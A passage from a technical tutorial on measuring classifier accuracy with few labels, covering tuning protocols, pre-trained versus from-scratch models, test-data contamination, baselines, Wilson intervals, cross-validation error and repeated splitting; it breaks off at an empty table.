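Cross-validation takes about five times as much computing as a fixed split, so trying 50 settings takes 250 training runs instead of 50. With 500 labels, the extra computing is usually manageable. Buturović didn't test whether a fixed split would do better if it also had 250 runs.

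### Passes over the data and weight updates

The length of training also needs attention when the dataset shrinks. An update changes the weights once, after a single batch. With $n$ images, batches of $B$ images and $E$ passes, the number of updates is

$$U = \frac{E\,n}{B}$$

With the same number of passes and the same batch size, a training set ten times smaller gets a tenth of the updates. For batches of 100 images, this gives:

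| Training images | Updates in 200 passes | Passes needed for 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

If accuracy falls when a network is trained for 200 passes on only 500 images, the cause could be having fewer images or making fewer updates. Keeping the number of updates equal means the network sees each image 100 times as often, which gives it more chance to memorise them. Shrinking the batch in proportion keeps both updates and passes equal, but here it would mean batches of one image, which make the updates very noisy. Many networks can't train properly on batches that small.

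This confound may be present in the image benchmark too. Brigato and colleagues fixed the number of passes at 500 for ciFAIR-10 and searched over batch sizes of 10, 25 and 50. A batch size of 10 gives 25,000 updates, while a batch size of 50 gives 5,000. Small batches may have performed better partly because they allowed more training.

The number of updates also changes the effect of weight decay. Without gradients from the loss, the default settings would shrink each weight by a factor of 0.99999 per update, which removes 63% of the weight over 100,000 updates but only 1% over 1,000. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, makes both figures larger. So if a model is trained on a small dataset for the same number of passes as on a large one, the default weight decay may do almost nothing.

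The benchmark's tuned settings fit this explanation fairly well. The product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of updates is between 0.6 and 1.2 on four of the five datasets, and 3.0 on the satellite images. With the default settings, it is 1.0 over 100,000 updates. Five searches are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that weight decay should rise when the number of updates falls.

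Too few updates can also make training fail. On one of Schick and Schütze's practical tasks, the model gave every text the same label until they doubled the number of updates. On another, with 77 classes, the final classifier couldn't fit its training data after 2,000 updates but could after 5,000.

It is usually best to treat training length as a setting to tune separately at each training set size. Any schedule that lowers the learning rate during training then has to stretch or shrink to match. This measures what the procedure can achieve with $n$ labels, which is normally the goal. To isolate the effect of the images themselves, it helps to train on the small set twice, once with as many passes as the larger set gets and once with as many updates. If the two scores agree, training length hardly matters.

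### A tuning protocol for 500 labels

For the running example, with 50 images in each of ten classes and no pre-training, a reasonable protocol is:

1. Lock away the test set and count every other label used for any decision as part of the 500.
2. Split the 500 images into five folds of 100, with ten images per class in each. Keep images from the same source, such as one patient, in the same fold.
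3. Draw 50 random combinations of learning rate (0.0001 to 0.1), weight decay (0.00001 to 0.1) and training length (5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 updates). Draw the first two on a logarithmic scale, use batches of 10, and add the default settings as one more combination.
4. Train each combination on four folds and score it on the fifth, for all five folds. Restart any run that predicts a single class or can't fit half of its training images, and count the restart as part of the procedure.
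5. Pick the combination with the best average. If it lies at the edge of a range, widen the range. If several are about equally good, avoid those close to settings that diverged.
6. Retrain on all 500 images with several seeds, then score those networks once on the test set.
7. Repeat the whole search for each new training draw, and give every method under comparison the same number of combinations.

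Even if every run lasts 25,000 updates, the 250 runs for 50 combinations process about 62 million images. That is about as many as six runs of 200 passes over the full 50,000, although small batches use a graphics card less efficiently. If repeating the search for ten draws takes too much compute, three searches are much better than one, and the remaining draws can reuse their settings. The report should then state that the reused settings depend on labels outside those draws.

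Retraining on 500 images after tuning on 400 can use the same number of passes, which means 25% more updates, or the same number of updates, which means 20% fewer passes. Either is fine at this scale, as long as the researchers choose before anyone sees the test score.

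## Training from scratch or starting from a pre-trained model

The tuning protocol for 500 labels was meant for a network that starts from random weights. That network has to learn everything from those 500 images, including what an edge or a patch of fur looks like. A pre-trained network already turns images into useful features, so it only has to learn from the labels how those features relate to the classes.

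Starting from a pre-trained model changes what it means for data to be scarce. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained their model, TabICLv2, on about 35 million artificial tables. The longest stage of training alone used roughly 33 billion rows, at 1,024 per table. If a user gives TabICLv2 50 labelled rows, those are all its data about the task, but a tiny fraction of the data its predictions depend on. The expected error $\mathrm{Err}_n(F)$ still makes sense if we treat pre-training as a fixed part of $F$ and count only the task's labels in $n$. But two procedures with the same $n$ may use very different amounts of data in total.

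### How each method uses the labels

The simplest option is to freeze the pre-trained network and train a linear classifier on its output. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for input $x$, the classifier is $g_w(\phi(x))$, and the labels determine only $w$. With 384 features and ten classes, $w$ has 3,850 weights, whereas the network may have hundreds of millions. Fitting so few weights makes the result fairly stable, but the classifier can't recover information that the features leave out.

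Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the pre-trained network's weights, often just those in the last block of layers, on the task's labels. This adapts the features to the task, but it also makes overfitting easier and adds settings to tune, such as the number of layers to unfreeze.

Tabular models like TabICLv2 take the training set as input. Each step of pre-training draws artificial tables $D$, hides the labels of some rows, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to predict the hidden labels from the other rows:

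$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})\right]$$

The user supplies the labelled rows and the new rows together, and the pre-trained model outputs class probabilities without changing its weights. The user doesn't need to choose a learning rate or set aside a validation set, so every available label can serve as an example. Prediction takes more computation, because the model has to process the labelled rows along with the new ones.

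### A custom network that overtook the pre-trained ones

Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, classified cells in stained tissue from 303 colorectal cancer patients, using images only 40 pixels on a side. They capped the number of images per class at values from 256 upwards and held out 20% of the images for scoring. They trained eight networks from scratch and compared them with three pre-trained networks, which they used either with frozen features or with the last block fine-tuned.

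With caps of 256 and 512, the networks trained from scratch all lagged behind the pre-trained ones. The best was UNI, a large network pre-trained partly on tissue images, with a macro-F1 above 0.8 after fine-tuning. With a cap of 4,096, the results included:

| Network | Starting point | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CustomViT | Random weights | 0.92 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | Pre-trained | 0.78 |
| ResNet-RS50, fine-tuned | Pre-trained | 0.62 |
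| ConvNeXt | Random weights | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Random weights | 0.57 |
| UNI, frozen | Pre-trained | 0.52 |
| CTransPath, frozen | Pre-trained | 0.01 |

CustomViT is a small transformer (a network that compares parts of an image with one another) built for 40-pixel images. It was the only network trained from scratch to overtake UNI, so extra data alone wasn't enough to do so.

The size of its lead is doubtful. Kagiyama and colleagues split the cells at random, so cells from the same patient were probably in both the training and scoring sets, which may help a network that trains all its weights more than one that is mostly frozen. They used one seed, and they also used the scoring images to decide when to stop training. Each cap had its own scoring set, which may be why UNI did slightly worse with more data. The CTransPath result looks like a failed run. Its accuracy was 9% and its macro-F1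 was 0.01, which is what a classifier would get by giving every cell the same label when there are 16 classes.

Still, there is a good reason to expect a crossing. Kagiyama and colleagues point out that the best classifier on frozen features may be worse than the best possible classifier, and that more labels don't close this gap. In the learning-curve formula, frozen features can lower $b$, the reducible error, while raising $a$, the floor. Suppose the error is $0.05 + 3n^{-0.4}$ from scratch and $0.20 + 0.8n^{-0.4}$ with frozen features:

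| Labels | From scratch | Frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 37% |
| 500 | 30% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 23% |

These invented curves cross at about 820 labels. Fine-tuning should lower the floor, which is consistent with UNI improving from 0.52 to 0.78 when its last block was unfrozen.

### Spectra, tables and crowds

Raman spectroscopy identifies molecules by shining a laser at a sample and measuring how the scattered light changes in energy. Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *RamanBench*, compared 28 models on 77 datasets of such measurements. The median dataset has 235 spectra, and the median spectrum has 1,901 numbers. For each quantity or class label to be predicted, they rescaled the scores so that the best model got 1 and the median model got 0, with anything lower also counted as 0. The averages were:

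| Model | Pre-trained | Under 50 spectra | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | Yes | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| TabICL v2 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Mitra | Yes | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Extra Trees | No | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| TabPFN v2 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Random forest | No | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| ReZeroNet | No | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Extra Trees and random forest both average many decision trees. ReZeroNet performed best among the neural networks designed for ordered signals and trained from scratch. The pre-trained models still led on the smallest datasets, but the older methods were much closer.

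These scores are relative, so they show that the other models' advantage over Extra Trees shrank with less data, not that Extra Trees became more accurate. Part of the narrowing is probably noise, because a dataset with under 50 spectra leaves at most ten for testing. When chance often decides which model ranks first, the models' average scores move closer together.

Qu and colleagues ran a larger test with 16 labelled examples per task and up to 1,984 test rows. On 101 two-class datasets, the average ranks by AUROC were 4.00 for RealTabPFN-2.5, 4.11 for TabICLv2, 4.49 for Extra Trees and 4.91 for random forest. RealMLP, a neural network trained from scratch, averaged 6.00. TabICLv2 came second even though its pre-training never used fewer than about 300 labelled rows at a time. All the methods used default settings, which seems fair with 16 labels. Extra Trees wasn't far behind the top two,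 and average ranks don't show how much the methods differ in accuracy.

Language models were also tested on nine small tasks, with the tables written out as text. With eight labelled examples, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, was 53.6% accurate and TabICLv2 was 51.5% accurate. With 64 examples, TabICLv2 was more accurate, at 65.9% compared with 60.6% for Claude.

AlOtaibi, Eltahir and AlSubaie (2026), in *When Does Small Data Work?*, tested classifiers for monitoring crowds at the Hajj pilgrimage. Using data from laboratory crowds, they predicted how dense a crowd was from people's speed and direction, and whether people were moving through a corridor, a bottleneck or a counterflow. They used 20 train–test splits, the same for every method, and kept each short time window on one side of the split. The macro-F1 scores of TabPFN-3, a pre-trained tabular model, and CatBoost,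 which builds decision trees that correct one another's errors, were:

| Task | Labels | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 16 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| Density | 64 | 0.648 | 0.615 |
| Density | 256 | 0.665 | 0.637 |
| Flow type | 16 | 0.555 | 0.583 |
| Flow type | 64 | 0.671 | 0.661 |
| Flow type | 256 | 0.719 | 0.708 |

The differences were statistically significant for density but not for flow. With all the labels, a linear model narrowly beat the best pre-trained model on density (0.683 to 0.678), and tuned tree methods won on flow type (0.780 to 0.761). On a third task, density at a street festival in Lyon, a linear model did best with 16 labels and tuned trees with the full data.

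The classifier in the flow result may have used a shortcut. The label is the type of experiment, but there were only six experiments, and time windows from the same experiment could fall on both sides of the split. With thousands of labelled windows, a flexible classifier may partly learn to recognise individual experiments.

### Why the leading method changes

A plausible explanation is that pre-training supplies assumptions about which patterns are likely. With very few labels, these assumptions largely determine the predictions, so roughly correct ones help a lot. With more labels, methods that can use the data to correct wrong assumptions overtake those that can't. UNI was pre-trained on much larger images, which look quite different from a 40-pixel cell enlarged to 224 pixels.

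Older methods also have useful assumptions. Averaging many trees, or penalising large weights in a linear model, limits how far a few odd examples can move the predictions. That would explain why Extra Trees does much better than neural networks trained from scratch on 16 examples. Some other methods without pre-training may also suit datasets this small. In *Harnessing variational auto-encoder for binary classification in extremely low data regime*, Nedbal and Mahdian (2026) trained classifiers on 2 to 16 examples per class. A network that learns to reconstruct partly masked inputs while predicting the label did best on datasets with few columns, ahead of random forests and support vector machines. They didn't include a pre-trained tabular model.

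These results don't give a general number of labels at which to switch methods. On the cell images, the methods' performance crossed somewhere between caps of 2,048 and 4,096 per class, while on the Lyon task the linear model was already ahead at 16 labels in total. With a budget of 50 or 500 labels, trying both kinds of method is practical.

### When pre-training included the test data

A pre-trained model may score well because its pre-training data contained the test items. The score is then weak evidence of what the model learned from the small training set. Removing near-duplicates from the task's own data doesn't fix this, because the copies are in the pre-training data.

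This kind of leakage also distorts a learning curve. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to a share $q$ of the test items and has error $d$ on them. With error $e(n)$ on the rest, the measured error is

$$(1-q)\,e(n) + q\,d$$

Shrinking the task's training set leaves $q$ unchanged. If $q$ is 20% and the true error rises from 10% to 40%, the measured error rises by 24 points rather than 30. Copies within one dataset, however, make the rise look larger.

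A pre-trained model may have already seen the test examples in its training data. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) studied Tabula-8B, a language model trained further on about four million tables from the web. It was 99.6% accurate on a dataset about women in the US labour force, and they found that dataset's test examples word for word in the model's training data. They searched the training data only for the datasets on which the model did best, so the finding doesn't show how common such overlap is.

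Tabula-8B is Llama 3 trained further on tables. A control model, Llama 3 trained on general instructions instead, recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's performance on ordinary classification, so training on tables had added little. This comparison can't rule out that Llama 3's own pre-training, which both models share, included test data.

Training and test data can overlap even when they share no identical rows. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that answer questions about tissue slides. One widely used training collection included between 83% and 100% of the patients in four test sets. Another collection's training and test sets had no patients in common, but every hospital in the test set was also in the training set. Slides from the same hospital had much more similar features than slides from different hospitals,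 even when the patients were different, so a linear classifier trained on 50 slides could learn to recognize a hospital's staining or scanner.

### How much it raises scores

The average effect, where researchers have measured it, is often a few points. *FineVision* (2025) removed benchmark images from four training collections for models that handle images and text. Scores fell by 1.6 points for the collection with the least overlap and by about 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others. Gorla and Puduppully cite an experiment by Bordt and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost six points of accuracy on altered versions of familiar tables.

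Test data in the training set inflates scores more when it is repeated. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test into the training data of small language models. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more. Further training on fresh data reduced the gain. These models had to write out answers, so the numbers don't carry over directly to classifiers.

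Test inputs without labels seem to do much less harm. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, compared pre-training on unlabelled text from the test set with pre-training on other text from the same source, and found no sign of inflated scores across 25 classification tasks and three language models. This fits *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), which found that the largest inflation in ordinary tabular classifiers came from leaks that used labels or reused test rows directly. An image network pre-trained without labels is therefore less of a concern than a language model that may have been trained on the test labels.

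### Checking for overlap

The cleanest solution is to use a model pre-trained only on artificial data, which can't have memorised real test rows. TabICLv2 is one, so its result with 16 labels is more convincing. RealTabPFN-2.5 narrowly beat it but had extra training on real tables. Overlap between those tables and the test data could account for some of its lead, although nobody has shown that it does. Qu and colleagues raise the same possibility about TabDPT, another model trained on real tables.

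If the pre-training data is public, testers can search it for their test data. *FlexTab* (2026) found exact matches for 8 of its 158 evaluation tables. Exact matching misses tables with renamed columns or slightly different rows, so a search should also look for distinctive names and values. A match doesn't prove that the overlap improved the model's results. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found two test datasets in one model's pre-training data, but the model ranked fifth of nine on both, the same as its median rank on the other datasets.

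Comparing accuracy on test items that do and don't match the training data gives a rough estimate of how much seeing test items in training raises a model's score. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that one small language model, OLMo-2-1B, scored 4.3 points higher on items with exact matches in its training data. But the matched items may be easier. In the same paper, some models' accuracy differed by up to 15 points between two sources of questions within one benchmark.

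When a model's training data is secret, the best check for memorisation is a previously unpublished test set collected after the model's training cut-off. New data may be harder for other reasons, so it helps to use both the old and new test sets to score a classifier trained from scratch as well. If only the pre-trained model does worse on the new set, memorisation is a likely cause.

Another check is to score the model before giving it any task labels. If a language model gets 85% with no labelled examples and 87% with 50, the 50 examples added only two points. The 85% could come from legitimate general knowledge or from memorised answers, and this check doesn't show which. It also doesn't work for TabICLv2 or frozen image features, which need labelled examples before they can predict the classes.

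### Baselines to include

Every small-data test should include the first three baselines below. The others apply when the classifier uses a pre-trained network.

| Baseline | What a clearly better score rules out |
|---|---|
| Most common class, and random guessing | The score reflects only the class shares |
| Same procedure with shuffled training labels | The score doesn't depend on the training labels |
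| Logistic regression and Extra Trees, trained from scratch | A simple method would do just as well |
| Same network from random weights | The architecture explains the score without pre-training |
| Frozen features with a linear classifier | Fine-tuning was unnecessary |
| Pre-trained model with no task labels, where possible | The model could already do the task |

Always predicting the most common class is a baseline that needs no training, yet Gorla and Puduppully found that none of five recent papers on tabular language models included it. Tabula-8B was 94.9% accurate at predicting strokes, exactly the same as answering "no stroke" every time. It did no better than this baseline on 65 of 165 datasets.

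Random guessing should be a separate baseline because it can get a higher macro-F1 than always predicting the most common class. Koddenbrock and colleagues count a classification dataset as learnable if the best model's macro-F1 beats the most-common-class baseline by more than 0.05. One of their diabetes datasets meets this criterion because the best model scored 0.411 and the baseline scored 0.333. But the dataset's two classes are equally common, so random guessing would score about 0.5 on average.

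In a shuffled-label test, the size of the gap between the real and shuffled scores matters more than the p-value. AlOtaibi and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times for each task. For predicting pilgrims' fatigue from wearable sensors, macro-F1 was 0.1331 with the real labels and averaged 0.1313 with shuffled ones. The p-value was 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles, but they dropped the task because the gap was so small.

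Baselines trained from scratch need their own tuning. A network with random weights usually needs a higher learning rate and more updates than a pre-trained one, so reusing the fine-tuning settings would make pre-training look more valuable than it is.

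## How precise the score is

A classifier that beats a baseline by three points may only have had better luck. Three things in a test depend on luck: the training draw, the seed, and the choice of test examples. Suppose someone trains on $R$ draws with $S$ seeds each and scores every network on the same $m$ test examples. If the draws alone would spread the scores with standard deviation $\sigma_D$ and the seeds alone with $\sigma_\xi$, the average accuracy $p$ has a standard error of about

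$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{RS} + \frac{p\,(1-p)}{m}}$$

The last term is slightly too large, because different networks get partly different test examples wrong.

In the running example, with accuracy around 55%, suppose that $\sigma_D$ is 1.5 points and $\sigma_\xi$ is 1 point. There is enough computing for 30 training runs. The standard error is then:

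| How the 30 runs are divided | 10,000 test images | 100 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw, 30 seeds | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 3 draws, 10 seeds each | 1.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 30 draws, 1 seed each | 0.6 points | 5.0 points |

With 100 test images, nearly all the uncertainty in the score comes from the test sample, so more training runs hardly reduce it. The random choice of training examples matters most when there are 10,000 test images. The size of the test set is therefore the first thing to check in someone else's result.

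### An interval for the test sample

Suppose a trained classifier gets 85 of $n = 100$ test images right. If the images are independent, this is like tossing a coin $n$ times, where the chance of heads is the classifier's true accuracy $p$. The observed accuracy $\hat p$ then has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The usual textbook 95% interval replaces the unknown $p$ with $\hat p$ and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$.

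The 95% confidence interval based on the normal approximation works badly in small samples. For 17 correct out of 20, it runs from 69% to 101%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 images can't prove that the classifier is perfect.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the unknown $p$ in the standard error. It contains every value of $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

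with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 85 out of 100, the centre is 83.7% and the half-width is 7.0 points, so the interval is about 77% to 91%. Other cases are:

| Correct | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
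|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 69% to 101% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 85 of 100 | 78% to 92% | 77% to 91% |
| 850 of 1,000 | 83% to 87% | 83% to 87% |

The Python library SciPy computes it in one line:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(85, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
```

The interval describes one trained model. It leaves out variation from the choice of training examples and the random seed, so it is too narrow for the expected accuracy of the training procedure. It also assumes that test items are independent, so 100 brain slices from ten patients can't be treated as 100 independent items. It only applies to simple proportions such as accuracy or recall, so macro-F1 and AUROC need other methods.

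### Which intervals work in small samples

A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to check whether different kinds of interval do. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval in large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they simulated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

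With 100 test examples, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the test results thousands of times and measures how much their average varies, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval remained reliable at small sizes, as did a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. After $s$ correct answers out of $n$, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+n-s)$ distribution. For 85 correct out of 100, both intervals run from about 77% to 91%.

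Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran similar simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package that analyses AI test results. The intervals contained the true rate this often:

| Test examples | Wilson | Textbook | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.6% | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| 30 | 95.9% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| 50 | 95.2% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
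| 100 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The textbook interval does badly here because seven of the twelve true rates in the simulation were at most 10% or at least 90%. A classifier with 98% accuracy gets all 15 examples right about 74% of the time, and the interval then has zero width. On samples from real benchmark results, the textbook interval contained the true rate 84.9% of the time with 15 examples and 94.9% with 100. The Wilson interval's coverage was close to 95% or a little above it throughout.

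Wilson's interval is good enough for most small tests, but the Clopper–Pearson interval is more cautious. In Arawjo's simulations, it was about 10% wider than Wilson's and contained the true value 97.6% of the time. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 examples, and evalstats prints no statistics below 15.

A score's precision is harder to estimate when test items come in groups, such as several slices from the same patient. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text. The textbook confidence interval was unreliable in small samples, even with the standard correction for groups.

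### Why the spread across folds is misleading

With only 500 labels, there may be no separate test set, and the score then comes from cross-validation. Suppose five folds of 100 images score 49%, 51%, 55%, 59% and 62%. Their mean is 55.2% and their standard deviation is 5.4 points. The usual standard error, $5.4/\sqrt{5} = 2.4$ points, is unreliable here because it assumes the five scores are independent, and the models behind them share much of their training data.

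That would be right for five independent experiments, but any two of the five training sets share 300 of their 400 images. Each test image is also a training image in the other four runs. If the 500 images happen to be unusually helpful, all five scores rise and the spread between them stays the same. Statisticians have known since 2004 that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance from a single cross-validation for every kind of data.

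Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how large the true errors are. In simulations, a linear classifier with about 75% accuracy learned to separate two classes, and Varoquaux compared its cross-validation score with its accuracy on 10,000 new points. Error bars computed from the spread across folds were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Together with earlier experiments on brain scans, the simulations led to these rough bounds, which should contain about 90% of the errors:

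| Labelled examples | Likely error in the cross-validation score |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

If each prediction were an independent coin toss, the score would have an error of ±7 points at 100 examples. The rest of the error comes from differences between training sets and similarities between scans. Varoquaux warns that errors can be larger still with strongly correlated data or unstable classifiers. The median sample size in 642 brain-imaging studies was 89, so a typical study's score could easily have been off by ten points.

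### How selective reporting inflates published results

Errors of this size would do limited harm if journals published low scores as often as high ones. In *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) showed how many misleadingly high scores chance can produce. They had brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression. A linear classifier trained and tested on the full collection was 61% accurate. To imitate small studies, they then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people and cross-validated a classifier on each sample, leaving out one person at a time.

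With 20 people, 13% of the samples gave an accuracy of 70% or more, and individual scores ranged from 10% to 95%. With 100 people, only 2% of the samples reached 70%.

Flint and colleagues found that high scores were mostly due to small test sets. When they trained classifiers on 20 people but tested them on 300, none scored above 69%. When they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on samples of 20, it scored 70% or more on 30% of the samples.

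Suppose 100 research groups each test a classifier on 20 new people. Its true accuracy is 61%, and each group publishes only if it scores at least 70%. On average, 28 groups will publish, and the mean accuracy they report will be 74%. A reader who sees only the published papers will think the method is much better than it is, even though nobody has cheated. If each group tests 100 people instead, about four will publish.

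In a 2018 competition with 2,240 scans, 49 teams tried to detect depression, and accuracy on a large independent test set was between 60% and 65%. Many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. Flint and colleagues also cite a review that found lower accuracy in larger studies of schizophrenia, depression and attention deficit disorder, with correlations between study size and accuracy of −0.32 to −0.43.

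Varoquaux raises another possible explanation, that large studies face a harder task because they often combine different hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient. But in one study of autism, pooling data from several sites improved predictions. And the samples of 20 in the depression experiment came from the same collection as the full set, so they can't have been systematically easier. Chance and selective publication probably explain much of the difference in scores between small and large studies, though these studies don't show how much.

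Selection also happens within a single study. Varoquaux took scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the two labels in every other session, so that no classifier should have done better than 50%. Varoquaux then tested almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing on these data. The best scored 52% with all 12 sessions, up to 57% with six and up to 71% with four. Someone who tried them all on four sessions and reported only the best score would have had a publishable result, even though the labels were meaningless.

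The best test score among several configurations tends to overstate accuracy. If 20 configurations are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, the best score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. With 100 test images and 85% accuracy, that is almost seven percentage points. Real configurations share the same test images, which makes the inflation smaller, but readers can't judge its size without knowing how many configurations were tried.

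### Splitting the same data many times

More labels are the best remedy for a noisy score. When they are unavailable, repeated splitting makes better use of the existing ones. Someone with 500 labeled images trains on 400 chosen at random, tests on the other 100, and repeats this with a new random split and a new seed. The average score over $K$ splits is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's expected accuracy with 400 training images, for any $K$.

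Its variance has a simple form, which Eve and colleagues take from earlier work by Nadeau and Bengio. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score from one split, and $\tau$ the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same data. An average of $K$ scores involves $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, all divided by $K^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

The first term vanishes as $K$ grows, but the second approaches $\tau$. Every split reuses the same 500 images, so even a million splits can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having those 500 rather than others.

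A common approximation sets $\tau$ equal to $\sigma^2$ times the share of examples used for testing, here 20%. If one split has a standard error of 5 points, averaging over five splits reduces it to 3.0, 20 splits to 2.4 and infinitely many to 2.2. By this estimate, there is little reason to use many more than five splits.

Eve and colleagues found that further splits are often worth more than that. They used two collections large enough to measure each trained network's accuracy almost exactly. One has 294,912 images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to find cancer. The other has 650,000 Yelp reviews, and the task is to predict the star rating. They drew small sets for training and testing and kept about 245,000 images and 600,000 reviews in reserve. The error due to the small test set is the network's score on that set minus its accuracy on the reserve.

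They express the benefit of repeated splits as a "sample gain". A gain of 5 means that averaging over the splits reduces this error as much as a single test set five times larger would. With 50 repetitions of the whole experiment, the gains for accuracy were:

| Network | Task | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet101 | Tissue | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 (7.9 to 16.7) |
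| DenseNet121 | Tissue | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 (5.7 to 11.9) |
| MobileNetV2 | Tissue | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.6 (5.4 to 12.2) |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Reviews | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 (7.9 to 16.7) |
| BERT | Reviews | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 (5.2 to 11.1) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reviews | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 (4.3 to 9.8) |

The label budget was 400 images or 1,000 reviews for training and validation, plus 100 images or 250 reviews for testing. For the best tissue network, 20 splits with 100 test images each gave a score about as precise as one test set of 1,100 images would. The intervals are wide, and with only 50 repetitions the estimates tend to be 3% to 14% too high.

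The gain from repeated splits applies only to chance variation in the test sample. It doesn't account for whether the 500 images were unusually good or bad training material, so a gain of 11 doesn't make the estimate of the procedure's expected accuracy 11 times as good. Using 20 splits also requires 20 training runs, or 20 complete searches if the procedure includes tuning.

### Predicting the gain from the first few splits

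Testing the same image twice can be useful because two networks trained on different splits may give different answers. Eve and colleagues measure how far they agree with a quantity they call the redundancy:

$$\omega = t\,\rho$$

Here $t$ is the share of examples in each test set, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two networks' errors on the examples that both of them held out. With 500 images and test sets of 100, two test sets have about 20 images in common. The gain after $K$ splits is then roughly

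$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}$$

For some typical values, this gives:

| Redundancy | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 20 |

If the networks always fail on the same images, $\rho$ is 1 and $\omega$ is 0.2. Retesting an image then adds nothing, so repeated splitting can at most test all 500 images instead of 100, a gain of 5. Ridge regression, a linear method with no randomness of its own, comes close to this case, with a measured gain of 4.1 after 20 splits of simulated data. Neural networks vary more between splits, so they benefit more from repeated splitting.

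Researchers can estimate $\omega$ after three splits, or more reliably after five, and then decide whether to continue. Across 36 combinations of network, training size and score for the tissue images, the formula's predictions ranged from 0.38 to 1.29 times the measured gain. The median ratio was 1.04 overall but 1.13 for accuracy, so the formula tended to overestimate that gain. The estimate is a safer reason to stop than to continue. In a simulated trial, no run with redundancy in the highest third reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits, but many runs with low redundancy also fell short.

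The method needs a score that is an average over examples, so it works for accuracy but not for AUROC. With fewer than about 20 labels, the test sets overlap too little to give a usable estimate. The formula also does not account for test examples in one split often being training examples in another, which matters most when each example has a large influence. In simulated data with 5 or 10 labels, 20 splits brought gains of only 2.2 to 4.0, but were still better than five.

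### Why new seeds can't replace new splits

A common practice is to keep one split, train several networks with different seeds, and report the mean and spread of their scores. The spread shows how much the seed matters, but not how much the scores would change with other training or test examples, because every run uses the same ones.

Eve and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on simulated data with 100 training examples. Both used 20 training runs, so they took the same amount of computing. The sample gains were:

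| Method | 20 seeds on one split | 20 new splits |
|---|---|---|
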